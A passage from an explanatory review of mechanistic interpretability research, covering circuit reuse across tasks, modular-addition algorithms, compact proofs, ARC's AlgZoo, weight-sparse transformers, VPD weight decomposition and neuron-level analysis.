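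A study of one task can't show whether that task's circuit differs from the circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared six tasks in five models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters each, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The tasks were IOI, two-digit addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

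For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every part of the model contributed to the answer and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task circuit contains the parts that appear in at least half of these. They then measured two properties:

- Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit.
- The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks.

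When the circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, the median reuse was 89%, which means different examples of a task had similar circuits. But the specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points, so ablating the circuit for addition, for example, damaged another task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. With single neurons, the median reuse was only 4%, but the gap was 29 points.

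They repeated the experiment with SAE features on one model, Gemma 2 2B, using public SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer. The gaps in this table are percentages of each task's normal accuracy.

| Parts | Average reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

SAE features behaved much like neurons, although their task circuits were about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 features. Features were reused more than neurons, but much of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Larger SAEs gave similar results in the three tasks where the researchers tried them.

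The IOI result helps explain the low reuse. Ablating all 256 features in the task circuit left the model's accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top features of each example made the correct name more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

The model may still use the same algorithm each time. In Makelov's scheme, "recipient = Mary" and "recipient = Anna" are separate features, so two sentences with different names would share few features even if the model handled them in the same way. A list of the features that most examples share would therefore not reveal the common algorithm. To find it, we would need to show that the features for different names play the same role, for instance by swapping them as Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California.

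The circuits also depended heavily on the method used to find them. Li and Subramani estimated each part's contribution in two ways and measured the overlap between circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For heads and MLP layers, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that the first method found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Someone comparing circuits from different papers could therefore easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between tasks.

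### What overlap between tasks means

Earlier work often treated shared parts as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani cite a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its attention heads with a circuit for questions about coloured objects. Both tasks involve picking one item from several and copying it, which could explain the overlap.

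However, Li and Subramani also found large overlaps between tasks as different as addition and science questions. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 entire MLP layers and three attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Parts like these may be necessary for almost anything the model does, in which case sharing them would be weak evidence of a common algorithm.

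Still, there is no reason a model should keep its tasks separate. General operations for finding and copying information could help it deal with new situations, and they would be worth understanding in their own right. But a circuit made mostly of such operations reveals little about how the model does a particular task. Li and Subramani didn't test tasks that require several steps or longer answers, where the pattern might differ.

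### From one model to another

There is less evidence on whether a circuit carries over to another model. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, a larger model from the same family, and again found a small set of heads that directly influenced the answer. Some of these heads didn't attend to either name, though, so the larger model seems to do something more complicated.

The contrast between large parts and neurons held in all five of Li and Subramani's models. It describes how circuits vary, so two models could share it and still complete the sentence by different steps. Small networks trained on the same task sometimes learn different algorithms, and even Gemma and Llama models of similar size differed in whether steering at the line break changed a later rhyme. A circuit found in one model is therefore a good hypothesis about another, but researchers have to test it there.

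### Why not read the circuit from the weights?

A network's weights are the same for every input, so an explanation based on them might not depend on the choice of prompts. The direct connection between two transcoder features has a fixed strength, dₛ · eₜ, so researchers could compute it for every pair and draw one diagram for the whole network.

Features in superposition overlap, so almost every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Attribution graphs avoid much of this problem by including only the features active on one prompt.

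In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic call a connection interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a transcoder with 4,096 features, then calculated the roughly 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

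In one example, the model has to finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" with "E" after the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make the predictions worse. It does little harm because other paths in the model outweigh it, but someone reading the weights would think it was the most important thing the model had learned about "IN".

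To separate such connections from useful ones, Turner and colleagues measured two quantities. Helpfulness is the average rise in the prediction loss when they remove a connection, so it is negative for a harmful one. Effectiveness estimates how much the connection changes the output probabilities, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average over the text of Varₚ(a)

Here a is the list of amounts the connection adds to the scores of the possible next tokens, and Varₚ is the variance of those amounts, weighted by each token's probability p. If a connection changes the score of only one token, adding c to it, the variance is c²p(1 − p) and the effectiveness is half of that. A connection that adds 2 to a token with a probability of 0.001 has an effectiveness of about 0.002, while one that adds 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105. The second connection adds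 less but is about 50 times as effective, because its token is much more likely to come next.

Sorting by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and put "E" second. Some interference remained, since some moderately effective connections were harmful, but the most effective ones were overwhelmingly helpful. Strength alone was unreliable. The strongest connections of a feature for Chinese text led to sensible outputs, but those of a feature for French word endings led to Arabic script.

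Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% would still be about 50 million connections, many times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of all connections were helpful on average. About 2.4% of them accounted for 90% of the total benefit, but even 2% of the full set is roughly twice the number of parameters in the original model.

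Interference is therefore only part of the obstacle to a global circuit. Turner and colleagues suspect a better way of dividing up the network would need far fewer connections. They also warn that their measurements would be hard to scale to large models.

### Describing a single weight across all the text

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) took the opposite approach, starting from one weight at a time. It reported how often a short description of a weight can predict where in a large body of text that weight matters.

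They set a weight to zero, found the positions where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short programs to identify such positions. To score a program, they kept the weight at zero everywhere except where the program said it mattered:

recovery = 1 − (L_program − L_normal) / (L_removed − L_normal)

L_normal is the usual loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_program is the loss with the weight restored at the chosen positions. If removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010 and restoring it at those positions lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. A description passed if restoring the weight at the chosen positions recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring it only at the other positions recovered at most 25%, and the description covered no more than half of the text.

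The researchers tested two sparse models, in which training had forced 98–99% of the weights to zero, and two ordinary dense models. The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights whose description passed.

| Model | On the original text | On new text | Reliably, over ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
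| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

In Pythia, 12% of the weights seemed to have a good description, but almost none did when the researchers repeated the test on other text. Sparse models did much better. For example, one weight in the code model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has separate input weights for numbers with one, two and three digits.

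Most of the successful descriptions involve a single token or its immediate neighbours, and the short programs could not easily express anything more abstract. Some of the weights that failed may therefore have a clear role that the method can't describe. A successful description gives only the places where a weight matters, not what it computes there. The new text came from the same source as the original, so the study doesn't show whether the descriptions hold for other kinds of text.

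## Has any trained network been explained completely?

A few very small networks have been explained almost completely. The best-known case is a transformer that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. It has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check an explanation on every one, which is impossible for a language model. They also know in advance what function the network computes and only have to find out how. Even so, researchers disagree about how networks like this one work.

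### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 30 gives 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to do this addition, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It quickly memorised those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get the others right too, which suggested that it had learned a general method.

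The network places each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the frequency k is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

To add a and b, it has to add their angles. It can do this with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

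sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

According to Nanda and colleagues, the attention heads and neurons compute these products together. The output weights then give each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the input, so the network can store them as fixed weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

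One frequency would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. Adding waves of several frequencies separates the right answer from the wrong ones more clearly. This table shows the scores if all five frequencies count equally, although their weights differ in the real network.

| Distance from the right answer | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | Sum of all five |
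|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 2.59 |

### The evidence and the gaps

The weights from the neurons to the output consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine at each of the five frequencies. A reconstruction from these patterns had an error of less than 0.55% of the weights' overall size. The functions cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93–98% of the variance in the activations along the matching directions.

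The ablations support the same account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the prediction loss significantly, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the loss from guessing uniformly among the 113 possible answers (ln 113, or about 4.73). Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same method with three or four frequencies each.

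This is much stronger evidence than researchers have for any circuit in a language model. But the five waves explained only 95% of the variance in the output scores, and 79 of the 512 neurons didn't fit the team's formulas well. The remaining 5% of the variance looks like noise, since the network did better without it. Still, an explanation that performs better than the network doesn't describe it exactly. The same problem arose with the circuit for names in GPT-2.

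A more important gap is in the middle of the computation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 neurons with formulas fitted to their activations, the loss rose by only 3%. The formulas describe what the neurons produce, but not how a layer of ReLUs, which can't multiply directly, produces the required waves. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the MLP layer as the remaining black box.

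They opened it in a simplified version of the network, where attention always gives both numbers equal weight. Each neuron there has its own phase φ, an angle that determines which sums activate it most. It computes roughly ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) and contributes to the score of answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

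∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over the whole circle, and each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. Added together, the neurons approximate the wave for a + b with an error of 3–5%, though no single neuron computes it.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Fixing the attention may lead the network to learn a different algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared fixed and learned attention on addition modulo 59. "The Clock" is the paper's name for the method that Nanda's team described. This method requires multiplication, which learned attention can provide because a head multiplies the vectors it moves by weights that depend on the input. With fixed attention, the network can only average the two numbers' vectors before the MLP layer.

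The average is the midpoint between two points on the circle:

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network therefore has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or, in the paper's image, which slice of the pizza. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the two numbers. The factor is a weakness because it is close to zero when the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, even though their sums are 8 and 10. Networks get around this by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. A Pizza network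 was right 32.8% of the time when restricted to one circle and 91.4% of the time with three.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the mixture of fixed and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at a higher share. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy, so their answers alone would not have revealed the difference.

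Many networks seemed to use neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6–12% of those with two to four layers passed the team's strict test for storing numbers on circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. The team left a detailed analysis of these networks to future work, so the well-known explanations cover only a minority of the networks they trained for this task.

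### Are they really different algorithms?

Two later papers by an overlapping group of researchers dispute this. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, for example, we can identify any whole number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In a network, each frequency similarly favours a set of candidate answers, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency. In the table above, frequency 14 barely distinguishes the right answer from one eight places away, but frequency 35 does so easily.

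Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge the Clock explanation more directly in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the networks that Zhong's team had released, including the Clock network, grouping neurons by frequency and looking at their inputs just before the ReLU. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a filled disc. Adding two vectors on a circle produces such a disc, whereas the Clock should produce a circle at this stage. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, the multiplication happens mostly in the neurons and hardly at all in the attention heads.

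Yip and colleagues had already found that the Clock and Pizza labels were not clear-cut. Their fixed-attention network should have been a Pizza, but its output scores fitted the Clock's formula better (an R² of 0.98, against 0.86 for the Pizza's). Most of its neurons also carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which boosted the correct answer where the Pizza's factor was close to zero.

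Part of the dispute is about how much detail the description of an algorithm should include. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that receive the two vectors side by side, and these represent the inputs on the surface of a doughnut. The paper counts this as the same kind of solution because the doughnut can be flattened into the disc. Such a broad account covers more networks but gives less detail about each one. Where the multiplication happens is a factual question, however, and it is remarkable that researchers could disagree about it in networks this small.

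### How language models add

Language models also seem to represent numbers with waves, although they do ordinary rather than modular addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the models represent a number as a combination of its size and its positions on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this representation a helix because it moves forward as it goes round. They propose that the models turn the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, much as in the Clock.

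For 36 + 59, a wave with period 10 would give the correct answer, 95, the same high score as every other number ending in 5. A wave with period 100 would score 95 higher than 85, since cos(0) is 1 and cos(2π × 10/100) is about 0.81. The size component could then rule out 195, which both waves would score as highly as 95.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a less orderly process. It traces arithmetic in several language models to a small share of their neurons, many of which follow simple rules. A neuron may be active when the answer is in a certain range, or when one of the numbers in the problem leaves a particular remainder when divided by a given number. Each of these neurons raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the correct answer usually ends up with the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

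The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that is active when the answer ends in 5 could get its input from a wave with period 10. The helix may therefore describe the representation, and the heuristics how neurons use it. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude has separate paths for the rough size and the last digit, which fits this combination but doesn't prove it. The periodic sums that Feucht and colleagues later found behind Llama's answers to calendar questions also fit it without proving it.

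The accounts differ on whether one general rule explains the neurons. If one does, researchers should be able to use it to predict what a neuron will do on sums they haven't tried. If the neurons are a loose collection of shortcuts, researchers may have to study each one separately. Even two-digit addition in a language model isn't completely explained yet, because Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't work out exactly how the MLP layers combine the two helices. The same step remained unexplained in the modular network.

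### Measuring an explanation by the proof it allows

We could measure how complete an explanation is by what it lets us prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that output the largest number in a list. Running such a network on every input proves how accurate it is, without requiring any understanding of the network. With 64 possible numbers and four places in the list, that takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs.

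A shorter proof has to use the network's structure. If someone shows from the weights that larger numbers always get more attention, and that the later steps copy the number with the most attention, they can guarantee the right answer for a huge number of lists at once. By this standard, an explanation is better if it gives a stronger guarantee for a proof of the same length, or the same guarantee with a shorter proof.

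The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. The main obstacle was the small errors that remain when a simple description replaces the real weights. If 100 neurons each have an unexplained error of up to 0.01, the total is likely to be about 0.1 if the errors are independent and random. But a proof that uses only the 0.01 limit has to allow for a total of 1.

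Yip and colleagues had this problem with their integral. They could bound its error without running the network on every input, but the bounds were 48–70%, at least about ten times the actual errors. They had a good idea of what the layer was doing but couldn't prove that it was nearly as precise as it really was. The bounds were still informative, because a worthless explanation would not have guaranteed an error below 100%.

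A proof of this kind also covers only the property researchers chose to prove. A short proof that a network is 95% accurate may leave out the structure that produces the other 5% of its answers. It would be hard even to state such a guarantee for a language model, because nobody has precisely defined what counts as a good answer to every prompt.

### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, uses a related test. Its *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC asks whether an explanation lets someone estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights. The estimate should be at least as precise as one made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

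ARC has worked most on networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. The smallest of these has 10 parameters and handles lists of two. The difference between its two output scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs, and the coefficients change between regions of the input space. In most regions, the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the network can make a mistake only if the two numbers are almost identical. This gives an error rate of about

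1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 / 13,000

which is very close to the measured rate. Getting such a precise figure from random inputs would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

For a full understanding, ARC also requires that the explanation not rely on too many unexplained coincidences. An unexplained fact with a prior chance of one in 2ⁿ counts as n bits, and the total should be no larger than the amount of selection that training needed to find the network. The explanation of the 10-parameter network had about 40 bits of unexplained coincidence, more than half of which came from some coefficients being nearly equal. ARC thinks this is plausibly low enough, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

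| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | almost 100% | fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less fully understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partly understood |

In the 432-parameter network, ARC found clear roles for five of the 16 neurons. One holds approximately the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Others compute similar maximums that leave out a different number. These maximums are useful because removing the largest number from a list makes the second-largest the new maximum. ARC used this idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand, though it needs 22 neurons.

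Many interpretability papers would present this as a success, even though ARC couldn't match most of the other 11 neurons, which have denser connections, to neurons in the handmade network. ARC also couldn't derive the 95.3% accuracy from what it had found. The standard is demanding, because testing the network on 10,000 random lists would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. We could reasonably claim to understand a network's main idea without meeting that standard. Still, if we can't tell from an explanation whether a network should be right 90% or 95% of the time, the explanation must leave out something that matters to the output.

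ARC made the 432-parameter network an open challenge and said a good enough estimate would be a major research breakthrough. People who took up the challenge described more of the neurons and found that the pattern of active ReLUs is quite stable after a large input. With that pattern fixed, they could treat the network as a series of linear steps. But they took the patterns from observed runs, and ARC wants an estimate that derives such facts from the weights. ARC has also announced a White-Box Estimation Challenge, which counts the arithmetic operations each entry uses and accepts entries written mostly by language models.

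### Training a network to be easier to explain

Researchers can also train networks to be simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, and the network can't easily spread one operation over hundreds of them.

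The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those found in ordinary models with a similar prediction loss.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to follow completely. One neuron in the first layer activates on any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The model then outputs the matching mark.

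Researchers also used a circuit for nested lists to predict a mistake by the model. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. This average is the same for one bracket in ten tokens as for two in twenty, so the researchers expected the model to lose track of the nesting in long lists, and they confirmed that it does.

Sparse models need an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with the same capabilities, partly because current hardware handles scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. Keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights has also been difficult.

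Small circuits for 20 tasks don't explain the whole model. Even in sparse models, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim couldn't reliably describe most of the weights they sampled. The pruning method used to find the circuits can also mislead. According to the post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, it found circuits that did well even on a nonsense task, and some circuits lost attention patterns that were important in the full model. A low loss after pruning therefore isn't enough to show that a circuit works the way the full model does. The quotation-mark circuit is more convincing because we can follow each step in the weights.

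Korznikov and colleagues got similarly small circuits by limiting the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Their model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 as the next word after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95% of that probability, and removing them left only 20%. For 14 of 15 other prompts, the team found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept at least 95%. Each circuit covers one prompt, and since it includes only MLP neurons, it doesn't explain what the attention heads contribute.

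It is unclear how much either approach reveals about ordinary models. OpenAI's team trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with small networks that translate activations between the two. When they changed an interpretable part of the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model's output shifted as expected on a few simple tasks. They consider these results preliminary, and the translation could go wrong in the same ways as a transcoder. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate one of their sparse ones, and each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse neurons. A full explanation of the sparse layer would therefore not explain its dense copy neuron by neuron.

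## Would neurons or weights be better units than learned features?

SAEs and transcoders add a second network to the one researchers want to understand. The second network has its own training objective, errors and random seed, which are the source of much of the doubt about features. Some researchers instead work with what the original network already contains, either by splitting its weights into pieces or by going back to individual neurons. Much of the field had given up on neurons because so many seemed to have several unrelated meanings. Goodfire has published prominent work on both approaches.

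### Splitting a table of weights

Bushnaq and colleagues call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each table of weights W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ

Each u and v is a list of numbers, and uvᵀ is the table of all products of a number from u with a number from v. Mathematicians call such a table rank-one. Δ is the remainder, which training pushes towards zero. Given an activation vector x, each piece computes v · x, which measures how far x extends in the direction v, and adds that multiple of u to the output. There can be more pieces than the table has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.

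A table can be written as such a sum in endless ways, and VPD looks for one in which the network needs only a few pieces on any given input. An auxiliary network takes the activations as input and gives each piece a score g between 0 and 1 at every token position. A score of 1 means that the output depends on the piece, and 0 means that the piece is dispensable. During training, VPD multiplies each piece by a number m anywhere between g and 1. A piece with a score of 1 therefore stays intact, while a piece with a score of 0 may be removed, shrunk or left unchanged, and the network's output should remain nearly the same in every case.

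There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones and also searches for the ones that do the most damage, which is the "adversarial" part. One penalty keeps the scores low, and another is larger for pieces that the network needs often. The second penalty addresses a problem the researchers had noticed, in which a piece seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when v · x was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

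### Why the pieces must be removable in any combination

It isn't enough to check that the important pieces give the right output when all the others are removed. As mentioned in an earlier section, a lookup table with one piece per training example would pass that check. A small invented example shows how.

Suppose a network adds two numbers, so its weights are (1, 1), and it has only two training examples, (2, 1) and (1, 2). The correct output is 3 for both. The natural split is into (1, 0), which passes on the first number, and (0, 1), which passes on the second. Both examples need both pieces. But we could also split the weights like this:

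- A = (1.5, 0)
- B = (0, 1.5)
- C = (−0.5, −0.5)

These also add up to (1, 1), and now each example needs only one piece:

| Pieces in use | Output for (2, 1) | Output for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 3 |
| A and B | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 3 |

A method that only minimizes the number of pieces used per example would select this split, although it has nothing to do with how the network adds. Getting the right answer now depends on choosing the right piece for each example. On a new input such as (1, 1), A and B each give 1.5 instead of the correct answer, 2.

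The split gives the correct output with one well-chosen piece and with all three, so its flaw appears only with two. If A explains the first example, B should be unnecessary there, and keeping it should do no harm. But keeping B raises the output to 4.5. The natural split does not have this problem.

Bushnaq and colleagues want this property so that researchers can combine explanations of single predictions into an account of, for example, how the model closes brackets, and then combine such accounts into broader ones. With the lookup table, the explanations {A} and {B} are each correct, but combining them gives an explanation that is wrong about both examples.

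### Results on a small language model

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on varied text. They split all 24 tables of weights in its attention and MLP layers into pieces, but left out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which the network used about 10,000. On average, 205 pieces had a score above zero at each token position, or about 2% of those in use.

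A piece contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on the table it comes from. The 10,000 pieces therefore contain roughly 15 to 38 million numbers, about as many as the 28 million weights they describe, while the 205 pieces at one position contain less than 3% as many numbers as the weights. So VPD reduces what we need to consider for one prediction, but its description of the whole network is about as long as the list of weights. That is still much better than in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, where the direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs outnumbered the model's parameters many times over. This comparison somewhat favors VPD, because it doesn't count the interactions between pieces.

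As a dictionary of features grows, its features tend to split into narrower ones. To test whether this happens with VPD, the researchers ran it with between half and four times as many pieces as in the main run. The number of pieces in use, as defined for this test, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and the quality of the reconstruction hardly changed. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of features in use rose roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. This is good evidence that something in the network limits the number of pieces, although a stable count doesn't by itself show that each run finds the same ones.

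The model's prediction loss shows how much the pieces miss. The last column uses the same recovered-compute measure as the GPT-4 result in the section on what features leave out.

| What the network keeps | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| All pieces with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
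| All pieces with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The network did better when the supposedly dispensable pieces were kept at random strengths than when they were removed, so those pieces must contribute something. Still, these figures are for a whole model, whereas the 10% figure for GPT-4 came from an SAE at a single layer. Bushnaq and colleagues think VPD compares favourably, though they caution that training may not have used compute equally well for both models. GPT-4 is also much larger, so nobody knows whether VPD would do as well on it.

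### Where the decomposition breaks

The results are much worse when the researchers search for harmful combinations. They let an algorithm choose how much of each dispensable piece to remove, and measured the KL divergence between the intact and altered models' predictions. KL divergence is the average of log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the intact and altered models give a token.

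| Steps of search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the altered model's probabilities are typically lower by a factor of about 2.3. With a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, a model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. After 160 steps, the altered model is therefore far worse than this uniform model. It must be giving high probability to the wrong tokens, even though the search changed only pieces that were supposed not to matter.

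The researchers don't demand perfect robustness, but they suspect a much more robust decomposition is possible and are unsure whether the present one is robust enough for explanations to add up. For now, the main reason for preferring VPD to a lookup table holds under random removals and short searches but fails under longer searches.

### Are the pieces better than transcoder features?

To compare the methods, the team replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active parts. How to count the parts isn't obvious, because a feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to several layers, while a VPD piece belongs to one table, and each MLP layer has two tables. The team counted in three ways: by active parts per table or layer, by the parts needed to reconstruct one layer's output, and by the total parameters in the active parts. VPD had the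 lower loss at the same sparsity by all three counts.

However, VPD had been trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained on each layer's output. The loss depends on the final output, so the test favoured VPD. When the researchers trained and tested the methods on the same objectives, VPD was no longer consistently better. It held up better when the test differed from the training objective, whereas the transcoders tended to overfit to their training objective.

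The team also compared how easy the parts are to interpret. They gave a language model several texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD pieces did about as well as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored scores below 0.1, and better than features from transcoders trained on the final output. Training a transcoder on the same objective as VPD apparently lets it match VPD's reconstruction, but makes its features harder to interpret.

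VPD's clearest advantage is in attention, which attribution graphs usually treat as fixed. VPD splits both weight matrices that determine where a head attends, so each attention score becomes a sum over pairs of pieces. For example, one piece in the second layer responds to forms of "to be" and another to "it", and together they make the model attend from the verb back to "it".

Most of these pieces extend over several heads. One head in that layer attends mostly to the previous token, and researchers would normally have called it a previous-token head and studied it alone. But other heads also attend to recent tokens, and VPD traces much of this to a single pair of pieces. Removing that pair's contribution from the scores destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Someone who examined one head at a time would have found several partial copies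 of what seems to be one mechanism.

The researchers also edited the model by changing the direction in which one piece writes, and the model's emoticon predictions changed as they intended. They don't yet explain how pieces combine inside the MLP neurons, where the nonlinear functions act. So their diagrams are still attribution graphs, which show the strength of each influence but not the function behind it.

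### The case for neurons

Neurons are an even simpler choice of unit. Finding them requires no training, and describing a model in terms of its own neurons introduces no reconstruction error. The usual objection is that neurons are uninterpretable. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer scored zero for interpretability, and in an OpenAI project from the same year, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure used.

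Nick Cammarata, who started that project, had also co-written *Zoom In*, the essay that introduced many people to a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. In October 2026, by then at Goodfire, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) that the field had misread this evidence. The essay, which he presents as a working hypothesis, proposes that networks rarely pack unrelated things into one neuron, and that researchers should study neurons directly instead of training SAEs to untangle them.

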